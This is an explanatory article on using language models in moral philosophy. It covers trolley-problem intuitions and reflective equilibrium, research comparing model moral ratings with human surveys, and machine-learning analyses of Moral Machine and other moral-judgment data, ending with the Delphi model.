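# Using AI systems as experimental instruments for moral philosophy

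## What does it mean to use an AI model as an instrument in moral philosophy?

Moral philosophers try to work out which acts are right, which outcomes are good, and why. Much of their evidence consists of judgments about particular cases, their own and other people's. Some philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists now also use AI models, mostly language models, which learn to predict text and can then answer questions and carry out tasks in words. They present moral cases to these models, train them on human verdicts or on the rules of an ethical theory, and look for moral distinctions in their internal activity. The model is an instrument because researchers take readings from it to learn about something else, such as human psychology, the content of a theory or, most ambitiously, morality itself.

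### Theories, intuitions and two trolleys

A normative theory is a general account of what makes acts right or outcomes good. On a consequentialist theory, whether an act is right depends on its results. According to act utilitarianism, the best-known version, an act is right if and only if it maximizes well-being. On a deontological theory, duties and rights limit what anyone may do, even when violating them would produce a better result. Virtue ethics is based on character, and the right act is roughly the one that a person with courage, honesty and other good traits would choose.

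Philosophers test moral theories on invented cases. In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, Philippa Foot (1967) imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer from one narrow track to another, with five men working on one track and one man on the other. In *The Trolley Problem*, Judith Jarvis Thomson (1985) instead imagined a bystander who can save five people by throwing a switch that diverts a trolley to a side track, where it will kill one person. She added a second case, in which the bystander is on a footbridge beside a very large man and can stop the trolley only by pushing him into its path. In both of Thomson's cases, acting kills one person and saves five, but people generally accept diverting the trolley more readily than pushing the man.

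Other things being equal, an act utilitarian thinks killing one person to save five is right in both cases. Yet the push seems wrong to many people. That reaction is a moral intuition, a judgment about a case or principle that seems true before anyone has argued for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuition* (2012) distinguishes intuitions from beliefs by a comparison with optical illusions. Someone who has measured two lines and found them equal can still see one as longer, and the push can still seem wrong to a convinced utilitarian. Philosophers nonetheless use intuitions as evidence. The entry's moral example is a surgeon who could secretly kill one healthy patient and save five others with the organs. Act utilitarianism implies that the surgeon should operate, but operating seems impermissible, and philosophers treat this conflict as evidence against the theory, though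 not as a refutation.

Philosophers usually deal with such clashes by using reflective equilibrium, the method of adjusting judgments about cases and general principles to each other until they fit. The political philosopher John Rawls, who proposed it, wanted it to start from considered judgments, those people reach when they are well informed and calm and have nothing to gain from the answer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, it is the dominant method in moral and political philosophy, and many philosophers follow it without naming it.

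Thomson's reply to Foot is a typical example. Foot had proposed that the duty not to injure people is stricter than the duty to aid them. The tram driver will injure somebody whichever way he steers, so he should injure as few people as he can. The surgeon would injure one person to aid others, which violates the stricter duty. Thomson sharpened the idea into the principle that killing one is worse than letting five die, and then argued that the case of the bystander at the switch is a problem for it. If the bystander leaves the switch alone, he kills nobody and lets five die. The principle therefore seems to forbid diverting the trolley, but Thomson judged that he may divert it.

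Either the judgment or the principle had to be revised. Thomson kept the judgment and looked for a better principle: a person may turn an existing threat away from five people and onto one, as long as the means of turning it don't infringe anyone's rights. Shoving a man off a bridge infringes his rights, but throwing a switch infringes no one's. A utilitarian would instead keep a simple principle and give up the judgment about the push, which philosophers call biting the bullet. In its wide form, the method also considers background theories, including scientific ones about how moral judgments arise, which is one way experiments can bear on ethics.

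### From acquaintances to surveys

Thomson's evidence about other people was informal. She reported on whether the push would be permissible: "Everybody to whom I have put this case says it would not be." Experimental philosophers think philosophers should check such claims more systematically. They study philosophical questions with empirical methods, chiefly surveys of how people judge cases. *Experimental Philosophy* (Sytsma, Reuter and Willemsen, 2026) places the field's contemporary beginnings in the early 2000s. The standard tool is the vignette, a short written case that a person, or now a model, judges. In a true experiment, researchers randomly assign participants to versions of a vignette that differ in one respect, so that they can attribute a difference in the answers to that respect.

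Sytsma and colleagues distinguish a positive programme in experimental philosophy from a negative one. Philosophers in the positive programme want to strengthen appeals to intuition, usually by surveying people's judgments properly, while those in the negative programme want to undermine such appeals. If people's verdicts on the push depend on the order they read the cases in or the culture they grew up in, a philosopher has less reason to build a theory on those verdicts.

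The two programmes can draw on the same data. The psychologist Joshua Greene and colleagues scanned people's brains while they judged trolley cases. Greene concluded that people are averse to pushing someone because they respond emotionally to the thought of causing physical harm, and that their willingness to throw the switch comes from calculation. Greene and the philosopher Peter Singer then used this finding to discount deontological intuitions and defend consequentialism. Brain scans do not establish that emotional reactions are irrational, but their argument presupposes that they are, at least in these cases, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experimental Moral Philosophy* points out.

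The largest survey of the trolley pair also shows how far informal polling can mislead. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries by 70,000 participants* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) found that, on average across countries, 81 percent chose to divert the trolley and 51 percent chose to push. Diverting was the more popular choice in every country, but about half of the participants accepted an act that everyone Thomson asked had rejected. Some of the gap may come from the wording, since the website asked what a man in the picture should do, not what he may do. The sample may also have contributed, because the participants were volunteers in a viral online experiment and about a third were young, college-educated men. Even a perfect sample would leave open whether the push is wrong, because people can be mistaken and their mistakes do not falsify a moral theory.

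### How a language model comes to have an answer

A language model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple units joined by connections that each have a numerical weight. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe how developers turn one into a chatbot in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the network processes text from websites, books and articles, often trillions of words. At each point it computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next, and an optimization procedure then adjusts the weights to reduce the prediction error. After "To be or not to", a trained model might give "be" the highest probability. The result is a base model, which continues texts plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Given the footbridge case, it might continue with an answer or with another exam question.

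Post-training covers the later stages of training, in which developers shape how the model answers and behaves. Much of it is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Developers typically fine-tune on sample prompts with good responses, then use people's rankings of alternative responses to favour answers that are helpful, honest and harmless. A chatbot's answer about the push therefore depends partly on what people have written about trolleys and killing, and partly on the developer's decisions about how its product should talk.

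A model may be able to do more than repeat what it has read. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting tokens, but Millière and Buckner call it a fallacy to infer that predicting tokens is all the model does. They are equally wary of taking correct answers at face value, partly because of contamination, the presence of test material, or discussion of it, in a model's training data. The trolley pair is so famous that a model could produce the standard verdicts from memory and fail once someone changes the details, so careful researchers write new cases.

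Researchers can take measurements from a model in several ways. In prompting, they give the model a text and record its response, or the probabilities it assigns to answers such as "permissible" and "impermissible". In fine-tuning, they train the model further and see how its answers change. In probing, they train a simple classifier, called a probe, to read a property such as moral wrongness from the model's internal activity. If a probe could separate cases of harm as a means from cases of harm as a side effect, that would show that the model's internal activity carries this information, but not that the model relies on it. To test whether it does, researchers have to alter the internal activity and check whether the model's answers change.

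### Five uses

Any one of three claims about the footbridge case could be true while the other two are false: that half of a large group of volunteers would push, that a certain model's answer is that pushing is impermissible, and that pushing is wrong. A survey can establish the first and a record of the model's output can establish the second, but neither establishes the third. Inferring one claim from another requires an extra premise, and the main uses of AI models in moral philosophy differ in which premise they need.

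Some researchers want to use models to predict how people would answer moral questions. They give a model vignettes and compare its answers with people's. *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning* (Almeida, Nunes and colleagues, 2023) reports such a comparison for four models, using the materials of eight published studies. For the trolley pair, researchers using this method would measure how often a model endorses the diversion and the push, then compare the results with survey figures. If the match is close over enough cases, the model's answer to a new vignette might stand in for a survey. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) discusses the boldest version of this idea, in which models replace human participants. If the method worked, philosophers could learn what people think of the push more cheaply than before, but they would not learn whether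 those people are right.

In a different kind of project, researchers use machine learning to search human verdicts for the principle behind them. Awad and colleagues single out two differences between the trolley cases. The large man's death is the means of saving the five, while the death on the side track is a side effect, and pushing him takes personal force. Two cases cannot show which difference affects people's judgments, so a researcher needs variants. Thomson supplied one in which the side track loops back towards the five, and only the body of the one person on it stops the trolley. The death now looks like a means, but no personal force is involved. In the survey, 72 percent endorsed diverting the trolley in this case, a share between those for the other two. This suggests that neither factor alone explains the difference in people's judgments, though Awad and colleagues note that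 many people find it hard to say whether the death in the loop is intended or merely foreseen.

With hundreds of variants of a case, a program can search for the combination of features that best predicts people's verdicts. The researcher then tests how well a candidate principle predicts judgments that were not used in the search, and infers which features people are responding to. People often cannot identify these features themselves. The test does not show whether the features matter morally, because a principle could predict human judgment perfectly and still describe a prejudice.

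Asking a model for its own verdict and asking it to predict human answers may involve the same prompt and produce the same reply. The two uses differ in how the researcher treats a mismatch. Suppose that a model calls the push permissible and most people do not. As a prediction of human answers, the reply is wrong. But a philosopher may instead treat it as an artificial intuition, which is a model's direct verdict on a case, taken as possible evidence in its own right. The disagreement may then be worth studying. *Philosophical Significance of Artificial Intuitions* calls this "non-predictive" research and argues for it on the grounds that irrelevant factors and misunderstandings sway human answers, and future models might escape them. The researcher measures the verdict and, ideally, how steady it is when the wording and order change. To draw conclusions about right and wrong from the verdict,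 the researcher must assume that the model is a reliable judge of them. This assumption is hard to defend without circularity if the verdict merely echoes the human intuitions in the model's training text.

A model can also serve as a test bed for a theory. A researcher might fine-tune one on thousands of cases with the verdicts that act utilitarianism implies, leave out any case resembling a trolley problem, and then present the footbridge case. The researcher measures how the model behaves on cases outside its training, and infers which cases the theory's rules don't settle and which of its consequences its supporters had not foreseen. Philosophers already test theories on new cases without models. Thomson tried her rights principle on a variant of the footbridge case in which the bystander only wobbles a handrail that the large man is leaning on. Wobbling it infringes no one's rights,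 so the principle seemed to permit it, and Thomson had to tighten the notion of "means" to get the intended result.

A model could work through far more variants than Thomson did, but its answers need careful interpretation. If a model with utilitarian training answers that nobody should push, act utilitarianism still implies pushing. The training may have failed to convey the theory, or earlier post-training may still dominate the model's answers. Even a model that applied the theory perfectly would show only what act utilitarianism implies, and a critic can accept that while rejecting the theory.

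Researchers can use a computer to derive contradictions without asking it for a moral verdict. They write principles and judgments as precise statements, and the computer searches for a set that cannot all be true. Thomson's objection to Foot, for example, might be entered as three statements: killing one is worse than letting five die; the bystander must either kill one or let five die; and the bystander may kill the one. These statements are consistent unless we add the premise that nobody may do the worse of two things open to them. Writing that premise down shows that we could avoid the contradiction by rejecting the premise, an option that is easy to miss in prose. Thomson herself, discussing another principle shortly afterwards, allows that facts about which acts are worse do not by themselves settle what is permissible.

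Such a search produces a derivation that anyone can check line by line, so it matters little whether a person or a machine found it. The derivation shows that at least one of the statements is false, but not which one. Philosophers then have to return to reflective equilibrium to decide which to reject. Beisbart, Betz and Brun's *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* presents a formal model of that method.

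## Can language models stand in for people in studies of moral intuition?

A language model can replace a survey only if there is reason to expect its answers to match people's on new cases as well as published ones. Researchers already have survey results for the published cases, so they need a substitute only for new ones.

### A correlation of .95

Much of the optimism goes back to *Can AI language models replace human participants?* (2023), in which Dillion, Tandon and colleagues compared OpenAI's GPT-3.5 with people on 464 short moral scenarios. The scenarios came from five published papers and ranged from yelling at a server to saving someone from an oncoming car. After being given 16 other scenarios as examples, the model rated the 464 on a scale from very immoral to very moral. Its ratings correlated with the average human ratings at r = .95. (An r of 1 means that two sets of numbers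 lie exactly on a rising straight line, and an r of 0 means that they have no linear relation.) In the one dataset that the researchers broke down by gender and age, r was above .93 for every group.

The researchers had not expected this result. They called it "just one anecdote" and suggested that moral scenarios may be unusually easy for a model. People's judgments depend heavily on whether somebody acted intentionally, caused damage and had a vulnerable victim, and a model can detect these features in the text. The disagreements between GPT-3.5 and people are consistent with that suggestion. People condemned coaches who rooted for the opposing team, but GPT-3.5's answers did not, and its answers were harsher than people's on killing enemies in war. Both cases involve two conflicting considerations, as do most cases that moral philosophers write about. Kurt Gray, a psychologist and co-author,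 went further in an interview for Axios' *Social scientists look to AI models to study human behavior* (2023), wondering whether researchers who get the same answers from GPT as from people still need to ask the people.

Almeida and colleagues found much more uneven results when they repeated eight studies on GPT-4, Gemini Pro, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 Chat. GPT-4 was closest to people overall. Its average answers correlated with theirs at .96 in a study of when deception is forbidden, permissible or obligatory, .92 in one on rule-breaking, .68 in one on causation and .58 in one on consent. The last correlation was based on nine data points, too few to distinguish it from zero.

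Some vignettes in the consent study describe a person who thinks carefully before agreeing to something, such as a medical procedure. Others describe a person who could have thought it through but didn't, or who is incapable of doing so. People rated the careless person's consent at least as valid as the careful person's, while the models rated it less valid. The models' answer is closer to the received view among philosophers and lawyers that consent has to be autonomous. A researcher who tested only the models would have found the received view confirmed and missed that ordinary people depart from it.

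### Changing a word or two

When models' answers match people's on published scenarios, the match may partly reflect memory. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) found that some classic psychological effects appear in models' answers only when the prompt names the experiment. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, by Sarah Schröder and colleagues, tests models on new scenarios. The researchers reasoned that a model performs well on text that resembles its training text, and that two sentences can have almost the same wording but very different meanings. If models respond mainly to wording, a small edit that changes the moral point of a scenario should change people's ratings a lot but models' ratings very little.

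The researchers took 30 of the 464 scenarios and wrote a second version of each, sometimes by changing a single letter. In one, a person who had cut off a local elder's beard "to shame him" now cut it off "to shave him". They randomly assigned 374 participants in the United States to the old or the new versions and had them rate each act from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Four models got the same instructions, including a warning that some behaviour might seem bizarre, and rated each scenario ten times.

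One of the 30 items is about somebody who works on a campaign to release wrongfully convicted prisoners. People rated this 2.60 on average, and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rated it 3.86. When "wrongfully" was changed to "rightfully", the human average fell to −1.35, but the model's only fell to 3.81.

| | Average change in rating after rewording | Correlation with people, original items | Correlation with people, reworded items |
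|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.20 | | |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | .97 | .46 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.42 | .99 | .53 |
| Llama 3.1 | 1.18 | .99 | .64 |
| Centaur | 1.25 | .99 | .61 |

Centaur did about as well here as plain Llama 3.1, and both models' answers moved roughly half as far as people's did. Centaur is a version of Llama 3.1 fine-tuned on about 10 million human responses from 160 experiments, which should have given it an advantage. Its developers claimed that it could simulate human behaviour "in any experiment expressible in natural language".

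With only 30 items, some of the comparisons are weak. Ratings of the old and new versions correlated at .54 for people and .83 for Centaur, and this difference is not significant after correcting for the number of tests. But when Schröder and colleagues predicted each item's new rating from its old one, separate lines for people and Centaur fit significantly better than a single line for both.

Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, replied that the reworded scenarios were partly to blame. They include "Person X rescued a tree from an injured kitten" and an elderly mosquito that misses an elevator. If people can't make sense of a sentence, their average rating of it is a poor target for any model. So the team reworked 72 published scenarios into new ones that made sense, varying the harm, the help, the intention and the vulnerability of the person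 affected. They collected ratings from 727 people, representative of the United States by age, gender and ethnicity, and tested four models, including GPT-5. The models' ratings correlated with people's at .97 to .98 on the old scenarios and .89 to .95 on the new ones.

People did find the disputed items more confusing. In a follow-up analysis of these items, the models' average error was 1.08 points larger on the reworded versions than on the originals. Controlling for confusion reduced the gap to 0.63 points, and also controlling for how much people disagreed reduced it to 0.44, which was no longer statistically significant.

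This is a good answer to the claim that models ignore meaning altogether, but a weaker explanation of the original result. The 95 percent confidence interval for the remaining gap runs from −0.21 to 1.08, so the data are compatible with no gap or with one as large as before. Some troublesome items also aren't confusing. The sentence about rightfully convicted prisoners is clear, yet people disagreed about it more than about any other item. Controlling for disagreement therefore discounts the kind of question on which a philosopher might want a survey, and Dillion, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis can't separate noisy human averages from real difficulty with contested questions.

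The age of the model matters too. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 all date from 2024 or earlier, while the newer GPT-5 had the highest correlation with people over the full set of 144 old and new scenarios, at .97. The gap of 1.08 points is pooled over four models, including GPT-3.5, so it doesn't show how GPT-5 alone handles the disputed items. But recent models don't always reach correlations of .90 or higher. On 36 questions about family and gender roles from a survey of 32 countries, GPT-4.1's predictions of the national averages correlated with the real ones at only .60.

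### What a high correlation can hide

Correlation doesn't measure differences in scale. If people rate three acts −2, 0 and 2 and a model rates them −4, 0 and 4, then r is exactly 1, although the model's ratings are twice as extreme. A high correlation is also easy to get when the cases fall into two widely separated groups. In the rewording test, people's average ratings were below −1.9 for 14 of the 30 original scenarios and above 2.3 for the other 16. A rater that gave all the good acts one score and all the bad acts another would correlate with those averages at about .99, even though it would rate shaking a baby until it has brain damage as no worse than whipping a pony.

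Matthew Grizzard and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o with 940 people on ratings of 60 situations, according to Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026). The models' ratings correlated highly with the human averages but differed clearly from them in 52 of the situations. One model used nine distinct scores and the other used 16, while the human averages took 57 different values. Moral philosophers often study small contrasts, such as pushing a man versus dropping him through a trapdoor, and a model that gives both acts the same score can't help with those.

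A model can also reach the same verdicts as people while attributing different motives to the person being judged. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, gave five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a story about a physician who either stays silent about fraudulent billing or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. In the main comparison, the models' average ratings of the physician's character across the four versions correlated with people's at .90 to .95. Yet one model with a correlation of .92 gave the physician almost the same rating for staying silent (4.09 on a six-point scale) as for going to the newspaper (4.08).

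The models' ratings of motives were further off. People rated a physician who reported the fraud as no keener to help others than one who stayed silent, and as 0.66 points more hostile towards colleagues. All five models rated the reporting physician as keener to help, by 0.65 to 3.52 points, and showed little or no consistent change in hostility. Someone using these answers to find out why people approve of whistleblowing would have reached the wrong explanation, even though the verdicts looked right.

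### Too little disagreement

Averages also hide how much people differ. One of the studies that Almeida and colleagues repeated concerns a company chairman who starts a profitable programme knowing that it will affect the environment, and not caring. In the original study, 82 percent of participants said that the chairman brought about the effect intentionally when it was harmful, compared with 23 percent when it was beneficial. GPT-4, Gemini Pro and Claude 2.1 reproduced the direction of this result, but they answered "intentionally" in every run about the harm and in no run about the benefit. GPT-4 did so even though the researchers had raised its temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are.

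Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024) ran 14 psychology studies on GPT-3.5 in *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*. They couldn't analyse six of the studies because the answers hardly varied, which they called the "correct answer" effect. Three of the other eight reproduced the original result.

Uniform answers make effects look bigger than they are. Psychologists often express an effect as the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the answers are. When answers are less spread out, the same difference between averages gives a larger effect. In a study of hindsight bias, the tendency to judge a risky act more harshly after learning that it ended badly, the largest effect among people was 0.83 standard deviations. The significant effects in the models' answers ranged from 1.43 to 5.97.

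Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) directly compared human and model disagreement in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, using 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 commenter judgments from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict in their own lives and ask whether they behaved badly. They ran each dilemma through ten models as many times as it had human judgments and compared the shares of "acceptable" answers. Even the best single models differed from the human share by 25 percentage points on average. Models came close when at least nine in ten commenters agreed. When commenters were split almost evenly, the GPT models were off by about 34 points, usually because they kept giving the same verdict. Assigning the model an age and a gender to imitate did not help.

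The models also gave a narrower range of reasons. Ten values accounted for 81.6 percent of those they appealed to, and autonomy alone for 22.3 percent, while the ten most common values among commenters accounted for only 35.2 percent. Reddit commenters are not a representative sample. The models also read retellings of the posts, while the commenters had read the originals, and this difference may explain some of the gap. It less easily explains why the gap grows as people disagree more.

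Philosophers are no easier to imitate than Reddit users. In *Can Machines Philosophize?*, Pizzochero and Dellaferrera (2025) simulated the 384 physicists and 151 philosophers of science who took part in a survey on scientific realism, roughly the view that successful science describes the world as it is. They told GPT-3.5 each physicist's field, type of work and experience, or each philosopher's stated position, and had it rate 30 statements such as "Electrons exist" from 0 to 100. The average simulated rating was within 8.4 points of the real one for physicists and 8.9 for philosophers. But the real ratings were much more spread out, with standard deviations 14.7 points larger for physicists and 12.2 points larger for philosophers. The simulated answers formed a bell curve, while the real ones were spread evenly across the scale or clustered at one end.

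The simulated respondents were also more coherent. On a score from 0 to 50 for how well a respondent's ratings of realist and anti-realist statements fit together, they scored 7.7 points higher than the real physicists and 5.0 points higher than the real philosophers. Some of this difference may be an artefact of the scoring, since the score rises as a respondent's ratings become less spread out, so cautious ratings near the middle would count as coherent. Either way, the higher scores are a drawback in a substitute for human participants, because reflective equilibrium starts from judgments that clash, and a survey of simulated people would make such clashes look rarer than they are.

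Part of the problem is how researchers prompt the models. Running one prompt 500 times measures the randomness of a model's output, and there is no good reason to expect that to match the amount of disagreement in a population. Dillion, Liu and colleagues instead asked models to estimate the disagreement, for example by stating what share of people would choose each point on the scale. These estimates were generally closer to the real distributions than the results of repeated runs. GPT-5's estimates of the standard deviation for each scenario correlated with the true figures at .53, which is useful but far below its correlation of .97 for averages. Its stated confidence in its own ratings was unrelated to their accuracy (r = −.02), so researchers can't use that confidence to identify likely mistakes.

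### Models alongside human participants

When a model gives a surprising answer to a new vignette, the answer might correctly predict how people would respond, or it might be an error caused by some detail of the prompt. Harding, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2023) point out in *AI language models cannot replace human research participants* that researchers can only find out by asking people, which the model was meant to make unnecessary. They add that moral opinion changes, sometimes quickly, while training data are a snapshot of the past.

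A defender could reply that scientists trust plenty of instruments on their track record. Flórez Sánchez (2025), in *LLM-based Simulations of Human Behavior in Psychological Research*, connects the dispute to the older question of whether a good record is enough to justify a simulation whose workings nobody understands. Even if it is, the record covers only the kinds of case that were tested. A model's success with ordinary good and bad deeds is some reason to trust it on similar cases, but much less reason to trust it on the looping-track version of the trolley problem. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) adds the practical worry that small changes in prompt format can alter the results dramatically. This gives researchers many chances to get the simulated sample they were hoping for, even without intending to.

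More modest uses of models hold up better. Dillion and colleagues proposed in 2023 that researchers use models to refine hypotheses and pilot questions, and Schröder and colleagues, though sceptical, accept brainstorming and pilot testing. Harding and colleagues doubted that piloting would work, because a model that reads fluently wouldn't struggle where people do. Newer evidence counts against this. GPT-5's predictions of how confusing people would find a scenario correlated with people's own ratings at .81, up from .31 for GPT-3.5. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) describes a related method, in which researchers read the reasoning of simulated respondents from different demographic groups to check whether they all understand a question alike. The researchers treat only disagreement among the simulated respondents as a signal, and people answer the finished questionnaire.

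Models can also write vignettes. Russo and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini retell more than 22,000 Reddit posts as neutral dilemmas, then kept the 7.2 percent that the model no longer identified as coming from the forum. Researchers can read a vignette before using it, so mistakes in vignettes are easier to catch than those in simulated data.

The most ambitious option is to combine human and model answers statistically. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) lists one proposal for doing this, the mixed subjects design, which treats models as "potentially informative observations" alongside human ones. Suppose a researcher wants the average human rating of 100,000 computer-generated variants of a case but can afford to have people rate only 100. The researcher picks the 100 at random and has a model rate all 100,000. If the model's overall average is 2.0, and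 people rate the 100 shared variants 0.5 points lower on average than the model does, the corrected estimate is 1.5. Even a badly biased model need not spoil the estimate, because the human ratings measure the bias, though only for the kind of case from which the researcher drew the 100.

How much the model adds depends on r, the correlation between its ratings and people's. With the best weighting, and with far more model ratings than human ones, 100 human-rated variants give about as much information as 100/(1 − r²) variants rated by people alone. That is roughly 1,000 variants at r = .95, but about 139 at r = .53, GPT-4o-mini's figure for the reworded scenarios.

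To learn how a population judges a single case, such as the footbridge, the researcher needs a different correlation, between individual people's answers and the model's predictions for those people. Dillion, Liu and colleagues measured something close to this by giving Llama 3.3 the sex, age, country, education, employment, religion and place of residence of 16,000 people who had taken the family survey. The model's predictions correlated with their actual answers at .28. At that level, combining the model's predictions with answers from 100 participants gives an estimate about as precise as one from 109 participants alone. Since the .28 partly reflects differences between questions, the gain on any one question could be even smaller.

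## Can machine learning find the principles behind human moral judgments, and would they bear on what is right?

A model could predict every survey result correctly without explaining why people answer as they do. Some psychologists and computer scientists use machine learning to find out why. They write a candidate principle as a formula based on the features of a case, fit the formula to a large set of human judgments, and study the cases where its predictions are wrong.

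### Principles as formulas

The largest dataset of this kind comes from the Moral Machine, a website that asked visitors whom a self-driving car should spare when it was bound to kill somebody. People in over 200 countries made roughly 40 million decisions. The dilemmas included 20 types of character, such as girls, female doctors, criminals and dogs. They also differed in whether pedestrians were crossing legally and whether the car had to swerve to spare them.

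Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, analysed 15,226,477 of these decisions, all about an empty car that has to hit one of two groups of pedestrians. In one of their formulas, every type of character has a weight, and the value of a group is the sum of its members' weights. If L and R are the values of the left and right groups, the chance that a person spares the left group is

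P(spare left) = 1 / (1 + e^(R − L)).

When the two values are equal, the formula predicts an even split. When the left group's value is higher by 1, it predicts that 73 percent of people will spare that group. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, finds the weights that best fit the decisions. The researchers call this their utilitarian model, but the name is imprecise because act utilitarianism counts everyone's well-being equally, while the fitted weights can value an executive above a homeless man if people's decisions did.

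Their deontological model ignores who the pedestrians are and applies only two penalties, one to a group the car must swerve to spare and one to a group crossing illegally. A hybrid model combines the weights and the penalties. The researchers fitted each model to 80 percent of the data and tested it on the rest.

| Model | Decisions predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Two penalties only | 63.0% |
| Character weights only | 71.9% |
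| Hybrid of both | 75.6% |
| Hybrid after four rounds of added principles | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |

No model could predict close to 100 percent of the decisions, because people disagree about the same dilemma. Even predicting the majority choice for every dilemma would match only 80.4 percent of them.

### What the formula misses

To improve the hybrid, a researcher might look for the dilemmas where its predictions differ most from people's choices. In a very large dataset this can mislead, because the largest differences are often in dilemmas with odd data. In one dilemma, the car was heading for a man, a woman, a girl and a male executive, with a dog and three cats on the other side. According to the data, 99.4 percent of 649 participants let the humans die, while the hybrid predicted 11.5 percent. In 44 similar dilemmas, between 11.3 and 25.5 percent did so, so the hybrid's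 prediction was probably closer to the truth than the data were. Agrawal and colleagues call the data noisy, but random variation could hardly produce such a result in 649 answers, and a recording error seems more likely.

To solve this, the researchers trained a neural network on the same decisions. The network has over 3,000 adjustable numbers, compared with 22 in the hybrid, and no built-in assumptions about the form of moral principles. Because it learns from millions of related decisions, its prediction for a dilemma can be more accurate than the recorded answers to that dilemma. The researchers therefore compared the formula with the network's predictions instead of the data. They call the method scientific regret minimization, because they think a theory should be judged only on errors that could have been avoided.

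Let f be people's true tendency in a dilemma, g the formula's prediction, and y the recorded answer, which equals f plus random noise. The average squared gap between y and g is then the average of (f − g)², which is what the researcher wants to know, plus the variance of the noise. Comparing g with the network's prediction instead of with y removes the noise but adds the network's own errors. With enough data, those errors distort the comparison less than the noise did. Agrawal and colleagues took the point at which the network began to predict answers better than the formula as a sign that they had enough data.

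The network and the hybrid differed most when a human was crossing illegally in front of the car and an animal was crossing legally in the other lane. The hybrid predicted that 69.9 percent of people would let the car kill the human. The network predicted 27.2 percent, and the recorded share was 30.1 percent.

Some invented weights show how the hybrid could go so wrong. Suppose that a human has a weight of 1.00 and an animal 0.10, and that the penalties are 0.80 for swerving and 0.95 for crossing illegally. The human's side is then worth 1.00 − 0.80 − 0.95 = −0.75, which is 0.85 less than the animal's, and the formula predicts that only 30 percent of people will spare the human. The two penalties have added up to more than the difference between a human and an animal. Now add a principle that gives the human side a bonus of 1.85 whenever the choice is between humans and animals. The human's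 side is ahead by 1.00, and the prediction rises to 73 percent. (In practice, the researchers refit all the weights after adding a principle.)

The researchers first added a principle favoring humans over animals, and another set of large gaps suggested one favoring the young over the old. The Moral Machine's designers had deliberately built both contrasts into the dilemmas, along with four others (fit and fat, male and female, high and low status, and more and fewer lives), so to that extent the method rediscovered the design of the experiment. In later rounds the researchers found subtler patterns, and they tested three of them on new participants in preregistered experiments, announcing their predictions in advance.

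The principle of saving humans over animals had an exception for criminals. When participants chose between a human and a dog, they saved criminals 11 to 28 percent less often than homeless men, old men or other adult men.

Another pattern concerned children who cross illegally. Suppose a girl is on one side and an old woman on the other, and an adult woman is added to each side. In a formula that adds up a weight for each person, the two added women cancel out and the prediction stays the same. But people's choices changed if the girl's side was crossing illegally, because they penalized a child accompanied by an adult more than a child alone. Three of the four differences the researchers had predicted were statistically significant, and seven of the eight comparisons where they had predicted no difference showed none.

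The last pattern appeared when there was no crossing signal to show who was crossing legally. If the car was heading for an athlete and the alternative was a large person, people saved the athlete at a rate about halfway between the rates for legal and illegal crossers. If the car was heading for the large person, they treated that person almost like an illegal crosser. The same asymmetry favoured women over men. People apparently gave the benefit of the doubt to those they already wanted to save.

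This work raised the hybrid's accuracy by only 1.2 percentage points. Someone who just wanted predictions could have stopped at 22 numbers. The benefit was finding patterns the researchers hadn't thought to look for, which they could then test properly.

### Getting features out of stories

Moral Machine dilemmas are already lists of characters, but most moral cases are stories, and somebody has to decide what features each story has before fitting a formula. For *MoCa* (2023), Nie, Zhang and colleagues had experts do this by hand for 62 moral dilemmas from four published papers. The experts marked five factors, including whether the harm was a means or a side effect, whether it took personal force and whether the victim would have died anyway. In one story, an explosives expert drops a cinderblock on a teenager who is about to set off a charge by accident. This kills the teenager but saves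 the explosives expert and a crowd. The harm is a means and takes personal force, and the teenager would have died anyway. Seventy-two percent of respondents called the act permissible.

With the factors marked, the researchers could estimate how much each one shifted the answers of people and of language models. Newer models gave the same answers as people more often overall, but the factors still affected their answers quite differently, which is a reason not to fit principles to the answers of simulated respondents.

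Marking morally relevant features by hand is slow, so Kwon, Levine and Tenenbaum (2023) used a language model to extract them from a story. An explicit formula then uses the features to predict a judgment. If the prediction is wrong, a researcher can check whether the model extracted the wrong features or the formula gave one too much weight.

*Morality is Contextual* (2025) also automates the choice of features. Its system, COMETH, groups scenarios by how people judged them, then has a language model name the contextual features that characterize each group. When the researchers asked language models to judge the scenarios directly, choosing from three possible answers, their rates of agreement with people were mostly only 0.44 to 0.46. It therefore makes sense to leave the judging to people and have the model name the features. However, a language model is likely to propose features that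 people have already written about, so it could miss one that influences everybody but that nobody has noticed. Other studies, such as *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026), look for moral categories in a model's internal activity.

### Delphi

The best-known attempt to learn morality from human judgments used no formula. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) introduced Delphi, a language model that takes a short description of an everyday situation and returns a verdict. Delphi returned "it's wrong" for "killing a bear", "it's okay" for "killing a bear to save a child", and "it's wrong" again for killing one to please a child.

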